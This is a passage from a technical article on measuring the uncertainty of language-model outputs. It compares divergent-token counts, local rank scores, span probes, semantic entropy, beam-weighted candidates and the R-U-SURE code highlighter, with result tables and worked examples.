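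The simpler version of DTC converts the number of divergent tokens directly into a confidence score. A response with no divergent tokens scores 0.95, and each divergent token subtracts 0.09, down to a minimum of 0.05 at ten or more. A second version raises the response's average token probability to a power equal to the count plus four. With an average of 0.95 and six divergent tokens, this gives 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60.

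Counting avoids part of the problem with dependent scores. In the "Spanish" answer, two models might differ on the first token, but both would predict the 22 copied words easily. Those words would add nothing to the count, whereas in an average they obscure the uncertainty about the first token.

In the researchers' tests, the second model was a smaller one from the same family. The table gives averages over the eight models and four sets of maths problems.

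| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of all tokens | 0.393 | 0.738 |
| Arithmetic mean of all tokens | 0.424 | 0.727 |
| 1 minus average entropy | 0.327 | 0.732 |
| UQAC, product over the attention chain | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| DTC, count only | 0.130 | 0.753 |
| DTC, count and average probability | 0.132 | 0.808 |

DTC improved both measures, so its advantage comes from more than moving the scores towards the middle. It also captures more than the length of the reasoning. On one set of problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right 97–99% of the time with no divergent tokens and 24–29% with 11 or more, depending on the second model. When the researchers divided the count by the length of the reasoning, accuracy still fell from 97–99% in the tenth of responses with the lowest rate to 45–54% in the tenth with the highest.

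The method can also work without probabilities from the model that wrote the response, which is useful now that several providers no longer return them. The researchers ran two small Qwen2.5 models on DeepSeek-V3.2's responses to four maths contests and counted the tokens on which the two models disagreed. They compared this count with the confidence that DeepSeek stated in the responses.

| Score for the same responses | ECE | AUROC |
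|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by DeepSeek | 0.402 | 0.837 |
| DTC, count only | 0.137 | 0.673 |
| Stated confidence adjusted by the count | 0.067 | 0.839 |

The count was much better calibrated, but DeepSeek's own confidence statements better separated right answers from wrong ones. The adjusted score kept the ranking from those statements and reduced their overconfidence.

All of these tests used mathematics, where many tokens follow strictly from earlier ones and a final answer is easy to mark. Nobody has shown that the same count would work for a biography or a legal summary, where two models may disagree about many harmless word choices. The researchers also set the constants by hand, including the 0.95 and 0.05 and the maximum of ten. They used 100 maths problems to choose a separate limit on divergence for each model family. On the hardest contest, the count-only version had an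 ECE of up to 0.283 with one model.

Running a second model takes more computation. The method also misses misconceptions that both models learned, because the models will agree on them and the token will not count as divergent. Shared misconceptions may be more common when the models come from the same family.

### Ranking tokens against their neighbours

LoRU (local relative uncertainty) needs no second model and no training. Zhang and colleagues designed it in response to their measurements, which showed that context can change the level of a score and that the link between scores fades within a few tokens. LoRU therefore asks whether a token is unusually uncertain for its surroundings. If *a*ₜ is the uncertainty of token *t*, its local rank is the share of the previous 20 tokens that had lower uncertainty, with ties counting half:

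$$r_t = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=t-20}^{t-1}\Big[\mathbb{1}(a_i<a_t) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}(a_i=a_t)\Big]$$

A token with an entropy of 0.5 ranks 1 if all 20 tokens before it had lower entropy, and 0 if they all had higher entropy. Once LoRU has the ranks, it can combine them in three ways:

- **ScanTop** finds the stretch of five neighbouring tokens with the highest average rank and scores the response by the average uncertainty of those five.
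- **PartitionTop** divides the response into blocks of 20 tokens, takes the highest-ranked token from each block, and averages their uncertainty.
- **WeightedAgg** keeps every token but gives more weight to sentences with high average ranks.

The ranks determine only which tokens enter the final score. That score uses the original uncertainty values, so a general shift in those values can still affect comparisons between responses.

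LoRU is unsuitable for short answers because the first 20 tokens have no full window before them and therefore no rank. In the 23-token "Spanish" answer, the only uncertain token is the first, so LoRU would not rank it. ScanTop needs at least 25 tokens, so it would fall back on the plain average, where the other 22 tokens obscure the first token's uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues added LoRU to several existing uncertainty scores. AUROC rose in 76.9% of 65 settings, and the average relative gain was 5.5%. However, these figures use the best of two or three variants in each setting, and a developer would not know in advance which variant that was. If each variant were equally likely to help or harm, independently of the others, at least one would help in 75% of settings with two variants and 87.5% of settings with three. The variants are not independent, but this comparison still suggests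 that the 76.9% is weak evidence for the method.

The results for a single fixed variant, PartitionTop, are more convincing on factual questions that take four steps to answer, where it raised the AUROC in 14 of 15 comparisons. Part of its advantage seems to come from covering the whole response. With the same number of selected tokens, choosing some from every block gave an average AUROC 2.0 points higher than choosing the highest-ranked tokens overall.

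Scoring only the highest-ranked stretch was less successful. The table compares ScanTop's average AUROC over nine combinations of model and dataset with that of the original scores and, where Zhang and colleagues reported it, that of five neighbouring tokens chosen at random.

| Underlying score | Original | Highest-ranked stretch | Random stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in predictions after small changes to the model | 0.592 | 0.566 | 0.548 |
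| Largest rise in uncertainty at any step | 0.539 | 0.567 | n/a |
| Average entropy | 0.619 | 0.539 | 0.539 |

With average entropy, the highest-ranked stretch did no better than a random one and worse than the original score. Of the three differences from the original scores, only this one was statistically clear.

Another measurement by Zhang and colleagues may help explain this. They looked at the first token of each intermediate answer in the four-step questions, where a factual mistake would begin. Its median entropy was 1.8 to 3.4 times the typical level in the response, depending on the model. But its average local rank was only 0.60 to 0.64, and 10% to 29% of these tokens ranked at 0.9 or higher, so many ordinary words stand out from their neighbours just as much.

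### The least confident pair of words

The stretches that ScanTop scores can begin or end in the middle of a word. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, use pairs of complete words instead. Their score needs only one response and the probabilities of its tokens. It first averages the token probabilities within each word, giving *q*ₖ for word *k*. It then averages every pair of neighbouring words and keeps the lowest result:

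$$C = \min_k \frac{q_k+q_{k+1}}{2}$$

Taking the lowest average over adjacent words is a compromise between averaging over the whole answer and taking the minimum over single tokens. Suppose ordinary words score 0.95. An isolated word at 0.30 then gives a pair average of about 0.63, while two neighbouring words at 0.50 give 0.50. The two neighbouring words count as more doubtful, even though neither is as unlikely as the isolated word.

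However, averaging within a word can hide doubt about its first token. The rare surname in the earlier example has a probability of 0.29, but its token probabilities average 0.76, and pairing it with a word at 0.95 raises the score to about 0.86. Qiao and colleagues describe their result as a local statistic, not the probability of a word or text.

Their main tests used seven benchmarks. The table covers four of them, all question sets, and gives the AUROC averaged over four models, using one of two measures of correctness.

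| Questions | Perplexity | Lowest token probability | Lowest pair of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| SQuAD | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CoQA | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The gains over the lowest token probability were large on SQuAD and CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, and small on the other two datasets in the table. On Natural Questions, the lowest token did better than the lowest pair for two of the four models.

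Answer length may have contributed to the differences. A longer answer has more pairs of words, so the lowest score among them tends to be lower. On these four sets, the researchers judged correctness by comparing each answer with a reference. Santilli and colleagues found that such comparisons can mark long correct answers as wrong, which favours scores that fall with length. This bias could also help explain why perplexity did worse than guessing on SQuAD and CoQA for Llama-2 and Qwen2.5.

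The pair with the lowest average can also miss the error. If the other words in the Haydn sentence score 0.95, "cheerful" and its neighbour average 0.55, while "Haydn" and its neighbour average 0.68, so the score comes from a harmless adjective. If the model is equally confident throughout a mistake, no pair stands out.

### Scores for whole claims

Unlike a pair of words, a claim can vary in length. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) defines a span as a continuous piece of text with a single unit of meaning whose uncertainty can be judged separately. In its example, a model writes that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901, but the correct year is 1903. The spans "Polish physicist" and "the Nobel Prize" receive uncertainty scores of 0.08 and 0.12, while "1901" receives 0.81. A single score for the sentence would be 0.52, which doesn't show where the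 mistake is.

SpanUQ computes these scores from the model's internal states rather than from token probabilities. It is a probe, a small trained network that reads those states from three of the model's layers. The probe finds the spans, which may overlap, and estimates their uncertainty together. It has about 25 million parameters and adds less than 3% to the running time, but it needs access to the model's internals and must be trained separately for each model.

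The training data contained about 293,000 spans from about 20,000 prompts. To label a span, the researchers had the model answer the same prompt several times and used the share of those answers that did not support the span's claim. If three of ten answers failed to support it, the label was 0.3. Against these labels, SpanUQ's AUROC ranged from 0.908 to 0.944 across five models.

These figures measure how well the probe predicts whether the model would repeat a claim, not whether the claim is true. If the model makes the same mistake in every answer, the label is 0 and the probe learns to treat the false claim as certain.

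### Dependence inside and between spans

Grouping tokens into spans removes the false impression that each token is separate evidence. If a name consists of three tokens, the reader sees one score instead of one low score and two high ones. When that score is the product of the token probabilities, it fully accounts for the dependence between tokens within the span, because by the chain rule the product is the probability of the name given the text before it.

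A span's score is still conditional on the text before it. In the Haydn sentence, the composer, birthplace and year would be three spans with scores of 0.40, 0.93 and 0.97. Their average is 0.77, although all three are wrong. A tool that highlights doubtful spans would flag only the composer.

Longer spans reduce this problem but make the score less specific. If one span ran from "Haydn" to "1732", and the linking words were certain, its product would be 0.36. The doubt about the composer would then also apply to the birthplace and the year. But the reader would not know which of the three facts to check, and a wrong year alone would make the whole span wrong.

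SpanUQ's labels also reflect earlier doubt, because the repeated answers are generated from the prompt alone rather than continued from "Haydn". Suppose 60 of 100 answers name Mozart and give 1756 as the year of birth. The claim that the composer was born in 1732 then has a label of at least 0.60, even if the token probability of "1732" after "Haydn" is 0.97. The probe still has to predict this label from a single answer, but the label is much closer to unconditional confidence than a token score is.

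Accurate scores for separate spans do not show whether the spans' errors occur together. If three spans each have a 40% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 6% if their errors are independent and 40% if they are always right or wrong together. SpanUQ combines its span scores into a weighted average, which correlates well (0.839) with the uncertainty of the whole response. But an average of the three scores in this example would be the same whether the errors were independent or occurred together.

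## Comparing with other texts the model could have written

It is easier to see whether two claims depend on each other across several texts than within one. When a model answers the same prompt several times, it writes each answer as a whole, so words that depend on one another change together from one answer to the next. Suppose a user asks who wrote a certain symphony and when that composer was born, and the model gives the following five answers.

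| Answer | Composer | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Mozart, born in 1756 | Mozart | 1756 |
| Haydn, who was born in 1732 | Haydn | 1732 |
| It is by Mozart (born 1756) | Mozart | 1756 |
| The composer is Mozart, born in 1756 | Mozart | 1756 |
| Haydn, born in 1732 | Haydn | 1732 |

The year 1732 appears in two of the five answers, a share of 0.40, although its token score after "Haydn" was 0.97. The share of answers estimates the year's probability given only the prompt. It includes the doubt about the composer, and nobody has to work out how strongly the year depends on the name. For *M* answers,

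$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ makes the claim}]$$

The answers also show the dependence itself. "Haydn" and "1732" appear together in 0.40 of them, while multiplying their separate shares would give 0.16.

This is an unconditional probability under the model, not the probability that 1732 is right. The estimate is also rough. If the true probability is 0.40, the standard error is 0.22 with five answers and 0.05 with 96. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) describes the same counting method for any event in a model's output, and its high variance.

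### Exact sums in older systems

Some older systems did not need samples because they could add up the probabilities of all the alternatives. A speech recogniser can store its candidate transcripts in a word graph, a network in which every path from start to end is one transcript. The confidence in a word is then the total probability of the paths that contain it, divided by the total probability of all paths.

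The forward-backward algorithm finds these totals without listing the paths. For each point in the graph, a forward pass computes the total probability of all the ways to reach it, and a backward pass computes the total probability of all the ways to finish from it. Multiplying the forward total at the start of a word by the word's own probability and the backward total at its end gives the total probability of all paths through that word. In *A comparison of word graph and n-best list based confidence measures*, Wessel, Macherey and Ney (1999) tested recognisers in English, German and Dutch and found that word probabilities from graphs worked better than those from a list of the best few transcripts.

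The same idea gives the probability of several words at once. Suppose a program that files contact details reads "Virginia Woods". It gives a probability of 0.6 to both words being a person's name and 0.4 to both being a place. Each word is part of a name with probability 0.6, and multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.36. But the two words always get the same label, so the probability that both are part of a name is 0.6.

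Culotta and McCallum compared these two calculations in their 2004 paper *Confidence Estimation for Information Extraction*. Their program labelled the words of contact records with 25 kinds of field, such as job title or company. To get the exact figure, they reran the forward pass, keeping only the labellings that contained the whole field with the right boundaries, and divided the result by the total for all labellings.

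| Confidence in a field | Correlation with being right | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum for the whole field | 0.573 | 0.976 |
| Product of the words' separate probabilities | 0.418 | 0.912 |
| Random numbers | 0.012 | 0.858 |

Average precision is higher when a score ranks correct fields above wrong ones, but it is high even for random numbers because most fields were correct. *Confidence Estimation in Structured Prediction* (2011) points out that the two calculations give the same score for a field of one word. The difference must therefore come from longer fields. For complete records, multiplying the exact confidences of the fields did almost as well as an exact sum over the record (a correlation of 0.608 against 0.626), perhaps because errors in different fields were less closely linked than the labels within one field.

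These sums are quick because each label depends directly on only the label before it. Labellings that reach the same label at the same word can continue in the same ways, with the same probabilities, so the algorithm adds their probabilities into one number. With 25 labels and 100 words there are 25¹⁰⁰ labellings, but the forward pass takes only about 62,000 steps.

In a large language model, the probability of each token depends on the whole prefix. Two texts that begin differently can therefore have different probabilities for every later word, so the algorithm cannot merge them. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) derives exact answers for models in which each step depends on a fixed number of previous steps, and uses sampling or search where exact answers are impossible or impractical.

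### Lists of safety labels

When the output is very short, a program can still add up the probabilities of most of the alternatives. Llama Guard, a language model that checks content for safety, writes "unsafe" followed by codes for the rules the content breaks, such as "S1, S3". A platform may want a separate confidence for each code. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) compares three ways to compute these confidences.

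Suppose that after "unsafe" the model gives a probability of 0.45 to the list "S1, S3", 0.15 to "S1" alone and 0.40 to "S3" alone. If the software always picks the most probable token, it writes S1, with a probability of 0.60, and then S3. The three scores for S3 are very different:

| Score for S3 | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Probability of S3 after S1 | 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 |
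| Joint | Probability of everything up to and including S3 | 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 |
| Marginal | Probability of all lists that contain S3 | 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 |

All three scores for S1 are 0.60, so S3 is the more probable code although it comes second. Doubt about S1 lowers the joint score for S3, but that doubt has no bearing on whether S3 applies.

Praharaj and Kasundra approximated the marginal score by searching through possible outputs. At each step the search follows only the tokens that account for nearly all the probability, and it drops an output once its probability falls below one in ten million. The table gives AUROCs on their own test set and on the public test set BeaverTails.

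| Model | Test set | Conditional | Joint | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | Own | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.824 |
| Llama Guard 2 | BeaverTails | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Own | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.906 |
| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Own | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.934 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.809 |

The marginal score also improved the choice of labels. On the researchers' own test set, it raised Llama Guard 3's F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.701 to 0.768.

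Not all of this gain comes from handling dependence better. The marginal score covers every code, whereas conditional and joint scores exist only for codes that the model wrote. In addition, language models wrote the roughly 2,300 texts in the test set, and other language models checked the labels.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Free text has far too many alternatives for such a search, and samples of it rarely match word for word. The five answers about the composer are five different strings, although they contain only two opinions. Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, measures the spread over meanings:

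1. **Sample** several answers to the same prompt.
2. **Group** the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. **Compute the entropy** over the groups instead of the strings.

If *P*(*c*) is the probability of meaning *c*,

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$$

The probability of a group can be either the sum of the token-based probabilities of its answers or its share of the samples. The five answers form groups of three and two, so the semantic entropy based on shares is 0.67. Treating every string as a different answer would give 1.61, the highest value possible with five samples.

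In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. The method's average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.698 for the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. The version that only counts samples did about as well and needs no token probabilities.

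If a model rewrites one sentence of a long text such as a biography, the new sentence may be about the person's family instead of their job, so comparing the two doesn't test the original claim. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question. This method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

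Whether the answers reflect doubt about earlier parts of the text depends on how such questions are worded. The model will answer "When was Haydn born?" with 1732 nearly every time, because the question already names the wrong composer. If the question is instead "When was the composer of this symphony born?", the year can change with the composer.

Judging whether two answers agree also introduces error. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the tools usually used for this. A general text-comparison model gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs of answers that contradicted each other on the key fact. A model trained to recognise implication gave only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length.

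Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement on right and wrong answers to the same questions. It improved existing methods in 120 of 126 comparisons, and the best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. It also takes less compute because it processes each answer once, whereas comparing ten answers with one another means checking 45 pairs.

### Weighted candidates instead of random samples

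Random samples of short answers often repeat one another. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, and 30–50% of the shortest answers were exact repeats. A frequent answer is a probable one, but its probability can be read directly from the model, so repeated sampling is a wasteful way to estimate it.

Their alternative uses beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the *M* most probable ones at each step. It ends with *M* different answers, *b*₁ to *b*_M, and the exact probability of each. The uncertainty of an answer *y* is its average disagreement with these candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

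$$U(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\big(1-s(b_i,y)\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(b_i)}{\sum_j p(b_j)}$$

Here *s* is the similarity in meaning, from 0 to 1. Suppose the candidates are "Mozart" at 0.50, "Haydn" at 0.30 and "W. A. Mozart" at 0.10. The uncertainty is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67 for "Haydn" and 0.33 for "Mozart". Semantic entropy would give both answers the same value, because it measures how much the answers to a question vary, not how uncertain any one answer is.

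Beam search ignores every text outside its list. Let *m* be the total probability of the candidates, *g* the gap in average disagreement between texts on and off the list, and σ the standard deviation of disagreement over everything the model might write. The error from ignoring the other texts is (1 − *m*)*g*, and the typical error of *M* random samples is σ/√*M*. Beam search is therefore more accurate when

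$$(1-m)\,g < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Nobody can compute *g* or σ exactly, so Fadeeva and colleagues derive a simpler condition, *m* > 1 − 1/(2√*M*). With ten candidates, their total probability must exceed 0.842, which it did for 22.7% of the trivia questions.

The simpler rule can fail because it uses the largest possible value of σ, while a guarantee would need the smallest. For example, if ten candidates have a total probability of 0.85 and all agree with the answer, while every other text disagrees, the true uncertainty is 0.15 but beam search gives 0. This error of 0.15 is larger than the typical error of ten random samples, 0.11. The condition *m* > *M*/(*M* + 1), or 0.909 for ten candidates, works in every case because σ is always at least *g* times the square root of *m*(1 − *m*).

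In practice, beam search did well even where neither rule guaranteed that it would. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), averaged over six sets of questions.

| Model | Sequence probability | Ten random samples | Ten weighted candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.410 | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.344 | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.471 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
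| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 0.292 | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.376 | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruct | 0.289 | 0.327 | 0.355 |

Weighted candidates did better than random samples for all six models, though several of the gains were within the margin of error. For the Gemma model trained to follow instructions, comparing answers did worse than the plain sequence probability. Multiplying the two kinds of uncertainty gave 0.345, the best result for that model.

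The advantage over random samples disappeared once answers reached about seven tokens, and Fadeeva and colleagues tested only short answers. In longer texts, the probability is spread over so many alternatives that any short list misses most of it. In a test with GPT-2, *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* reports a median error of 82% for beam search and 13% for importance sampling, which draws texts from an adjusted distribution and then corrects for the adjustment.

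### Tokens that change the outcome

Sampling whole answers from the prompt shows how uncertain the answer was, but not where in the text that uncertainty was resolved. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for that point in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) by sampling new continuations from every position in a text.

They began with one answer from GPT-3.5, usually a few steps of reasoning and a conclusion. At each position they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, put each one in place of the original, and had the model finish the text 30 times for each token. A second model extracted the final answer from every version. Weighting these answers by the probability of the token that led to them gives the distribution of final answers at that position. UQAC's partial sum also tries other tokens, but it keeps the later text fixed instead of having the model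 rewrite it.

The correct answer to one question was the actress Robin Tunney, and this was also the most likely final answer over the first 33 tokens. At token 34, where the model named an actress with a certain date of birth, it wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation from there gave Mia Sara as the answer. Confidence in the final answer was about 40% when measured at the first token and about 100% at the last.

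Bigelow and colleagues ran a statistical test for sudden changes of this kind on about 30 texts from each of seven tasks.

| Task | Texts with at least one sudden change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice maths (AQuA) | 30% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Writing a short story with one of two endings | 7% |
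| Following coin flips | 0% |

In most of the texts without a sudden change, the model favoured one outcome from beginning to end.

Some of the tokens that decide an answer are easy to recognise. In a physics problem, the model settled the answer when it wrote "9" (54% probability) rather than "8" (29%) as the first digit of an acceleration. In a maths problem, however, the likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by", and a reader would reasonably take a low score on the bracket to reflect a choice of style. A token's score shows that the model had alternatives, but only continuing the text from those alternatives shows whether they matter.

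The analysis used about a million tokens per text and cost roughly $2, which makes it practical for research but not for checking every answer. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that it might one day be possible to predict these tokens from a model's internal activity, without sampling. They tested only GPT-3.5, and newer models may have fewer or more such tokens.

### Marking code by comparing whole programs

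In *R-U-SURE?*, Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023) compare whole texts to decide which parts of a code suggestion to highlight. They assume that a model trained to complete code files produces samples of what a programmer might want to write. Their system generates 31 completions and suggests the most probable one. It then treats all 31 as possible goals of the user and labels each part of the suggestion SURE or UNSURE, choosing the labels to be as useful as possible on average over those goals.

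Usefulness depends on how much editing would turn the suggestion into the user's goal. In the paper's simplest example, each token contributes as follows:

| Mark | User keeps the token | User deletes the token |
|---|---|---|
| SURE | 1 | −1 |
| UNSURE | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Marking a token UNSURE rather than SURE makes it worth less if it is right, because the user spends time checking it, but reduces the harm if it is wrong. If a share *q* of the goals keep the token, SURE is worth 2*q* − 1 on average and UNSURE is worth *q* − 0.3, so SURE is better when *q* is above 0.7.

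Suppose 60% of the sampled programs save data with the json library and the rest use pickle. The suggestion imports json near the top and calls it ten lines later. The import has a token score of 0.60, but the call scores 0.99 because the import is already in the prefix. A highlighter with a cut-off of 0.7 marks only the import. R-U-SURE marks both tokens as UNSURE, because both are kept in 60% of the goals.

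The version Johnson and colleagues tested also adds a penalty for each place where the user must begin an edit, and it requires UNSURE regions to be complete pieces of code. The best mark for one token then depends on the marks around it, so the system has to choose all the marks together. A suggestion of 100 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of marks, far too many to try.

R-U-SURE instead builds a graph for each goal. Every path through the graph combines one way of editing the suggestion into that goal with one set of marks. At first, the best paths in different graphs may use different marks. The system repeatedly adjusts the values in the graphs to make the marks agree. If some still differ, it settles the marks one at a time, starting with the clearest.

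The researchers tested the marks on 45,000 examples from real files in Java, JavaScript, C++ and Python, using the actual rest of each file as the user's goal. They compared R-U-SURE with two simpler rules. One marks a token UNSURE when its own probability is below a cut-off. The other uses the cumulative probability, the product of the token probabilities up to that point.

| Method | F1 for predicting edits | Usefulness |
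|---|---|---|
| Token probability, cut-off 0.5 | 63.0 | 50.8 |
| Token probability, cut-off 0.7 | 64.4 | 58.4 |
| Token probability, cut-off 0.9 | 61.4 | 67.0 |
| Cumulative probability, cut-off 0.5 | 41.9 | 83.3 |
| Cumulative probability, cut-off 0.7 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
| Cumulative probability, cut-off 0.9 | 29.5 | 83.1 |
| R-U-SURE | 72.1 | 84.4 |

Johnson and colleagues observed that the token rule can fail to mark probable tokens that depend on improbable earlier ones, as in the json example. The cumulative rule instead marks too many tokens, because the product can only fall. Once the product drops below the cut-off, the rule marks every later token UNSURE, including code that would be the same in every version.

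The F1 results are better evidence for R-U-SURE than the usefulness scores, which the system is designed to maximise. Marking as much code as possible UNSURE scored 81.8 on usefulness, so this measure hardly separates the better methods.

Changing the definition of usefulness adapts the system to other tasks without retraining the model. For example, the system can decide where to cut off a suggestion or list the function calls that a programmer will probably need. Its lists of calls contained 3.56 correct and 2.10 incorrect tokens on average, compared with 1.18 correct and 3.04 incorrect for a list of every call in the sampled program.

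R-U-SURE needs no record of past edits, unlike the edit highlights in the programmer study, but Johnson and colleagues did not test it with programmers. R-U-SURE also relies on the samples reflecting what users want. If a model uses json in 90% of its samples when only half of users want it, the marks will also overstate how likely users are to want json.

### The cost of extra texts

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, although a system can produce them in parallel. R-U-SURE needs 31 completions and then between a second and a minute of computing, which is slow for suggestions that appear while someone types. Johnson and colleagues report that they trained a model to imitate R-U-SURE's marks in real time with comparable accuracy.

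Fewer texts are sometimes enough. On trivia questions, weighted beam search came close to its best PRR with three to five candidates. If a system already uses beam search to write its answers, producing the candidates takes almost no extra computation.

Another way to save money is to ask the model to assess its finished text. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for the probability that each line of a program is correct and will stay unedited. This takes one extra response instead of dozens, but the probabilities are the model's own estimates and are not calculated by counting alternatives.

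When a model reasons at length before a short answer, a developer might save computation by keeping the reasoning and sampling only the answer line again. These samples all follow the same reasoning, so they don't show what the model would have answered after reasoning differently. In the earlier example with two ways to reason about a problem, the model would write 12 in 99% of such samples, but in only about 60% if the reasoning were sampled again too.

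### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Comparing samples does not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy is not designed for such errors, which can come from misconceptions in the training data. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and all 15 random samples had the same meaning as that answer.

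Across models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The number of self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. The exact number depends on the sampling settings. Tan and colleagues used a setting that favours probable tokens, and more varied sampling would have produced differing answers in some cases.

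The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1 8B on science questions. In each column, the test compares correct answers with only one kind of error.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.941 | 0.866 |

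Semantic entropy was almost bound to do poorly on these errors, since the researchers selected them because the samples agreed. Methods based on token probabilities and internal states also separated these errors from correct answers less well. That result is more informative, because these methods do not depend on comparing samples.

A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model read the finished answer and trained a second probe on that model's internal states. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.845, and using the 70-billion-parameter model instead raised it to 0.879.

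## Models that write several words at once

Ordinary language models write one token at a time, and each score depends on the earlier tokens. Masked diffusion language models can write several tokens in one step, choosing each independently of the others in that step. This built-in independence causes a different kind of mistake.

### Filling in blanks

A masked diffusion model starts with the prompt followed by a row of blanks. At each step it reads the whole row, including any text to the right of a blank, and computes a separate set of probabilities for each blank. The software fills some of the blanks, usually those whose top candidate has the highest probability, and runs the model again. In the standard version, a token never changes once it is in place. Many systems divide the text into blocks and finish one before starting the next.

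Writing several words at once is attractive for its speed. At four blanks per step, an answer of 256 tokens takes 64 runs of the model instead of 256. *Fast-dLLM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites speeds of over 1,000 tokens per second for Mercury, a commercial model, and over 1,400 for Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion. The open models LLaDA and Dream, which most of the research uses, were much slower at the time.

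Suppose a sentence ends in two blanks that should be filled with "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. The model correctly gives "New" and "Los" 0.5 each in the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. The software then draws a token for each blank separately.

| Pair | Right probability | Probability with separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.50 | 0.25 |
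| Los Angeles | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 0.25 |
| Los York | 0 | 0.25 |

Half of the pairs are wrong, although the probabilities for each blank are right. Filling the first blank and running the model again would solve the problem, because "York" has a probability of 1 after "New". Without that second run, the product of the two scores is also not the probability of the text, because the chain rule requires the second token's probability given the first, which the model has not computed.

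The size of the problem depends on how strongly the blanks depend on one another. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, measure this with the conditional total correlation, which is the sum of the blanks' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole combination:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(y_i) - H(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

In the example, each blank has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair also has an entropy of 1 bit, so *C* is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the model fills all the blanks in one step, even a perfect model's output differs from the right distribution by at least *C*. With several steps, the minimum difference is the sum of the average values of *C* at each step, which is zero when the model fills one blank at a time.

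### What the scores mean

When a model fills several blanks in the same step, their scores are closer to unconditional confidence than ordinary token scores are. Suppose a model fills in a composer and a year of birth together, with scores of 0.40 for "Haydn" and 0.60 for "Mozart", and 0.40 for 1732 and 0.60 for 1756. The score for 1732 is 0.40 rather than 0.97 because it is not conditioned on the composer being Haydn. However, if the composer and the year are drawn separately at random from these scores, they will not match 48% of the time.

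If the model fills in the year one step after "Haydn", the year's score is again conditional on "Haydn". If a developer scores the finished text by running the model over it once more, each token's score is conditional on the words on both sides. "Haydn" could then score highly because a matching year follows it. When Yadav and colleagues scored LLaDA's finished answers to trivia questions this way, its average confidence was 0.999, although only 18.5% of the answers were right.

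### When filling blanks together is safe

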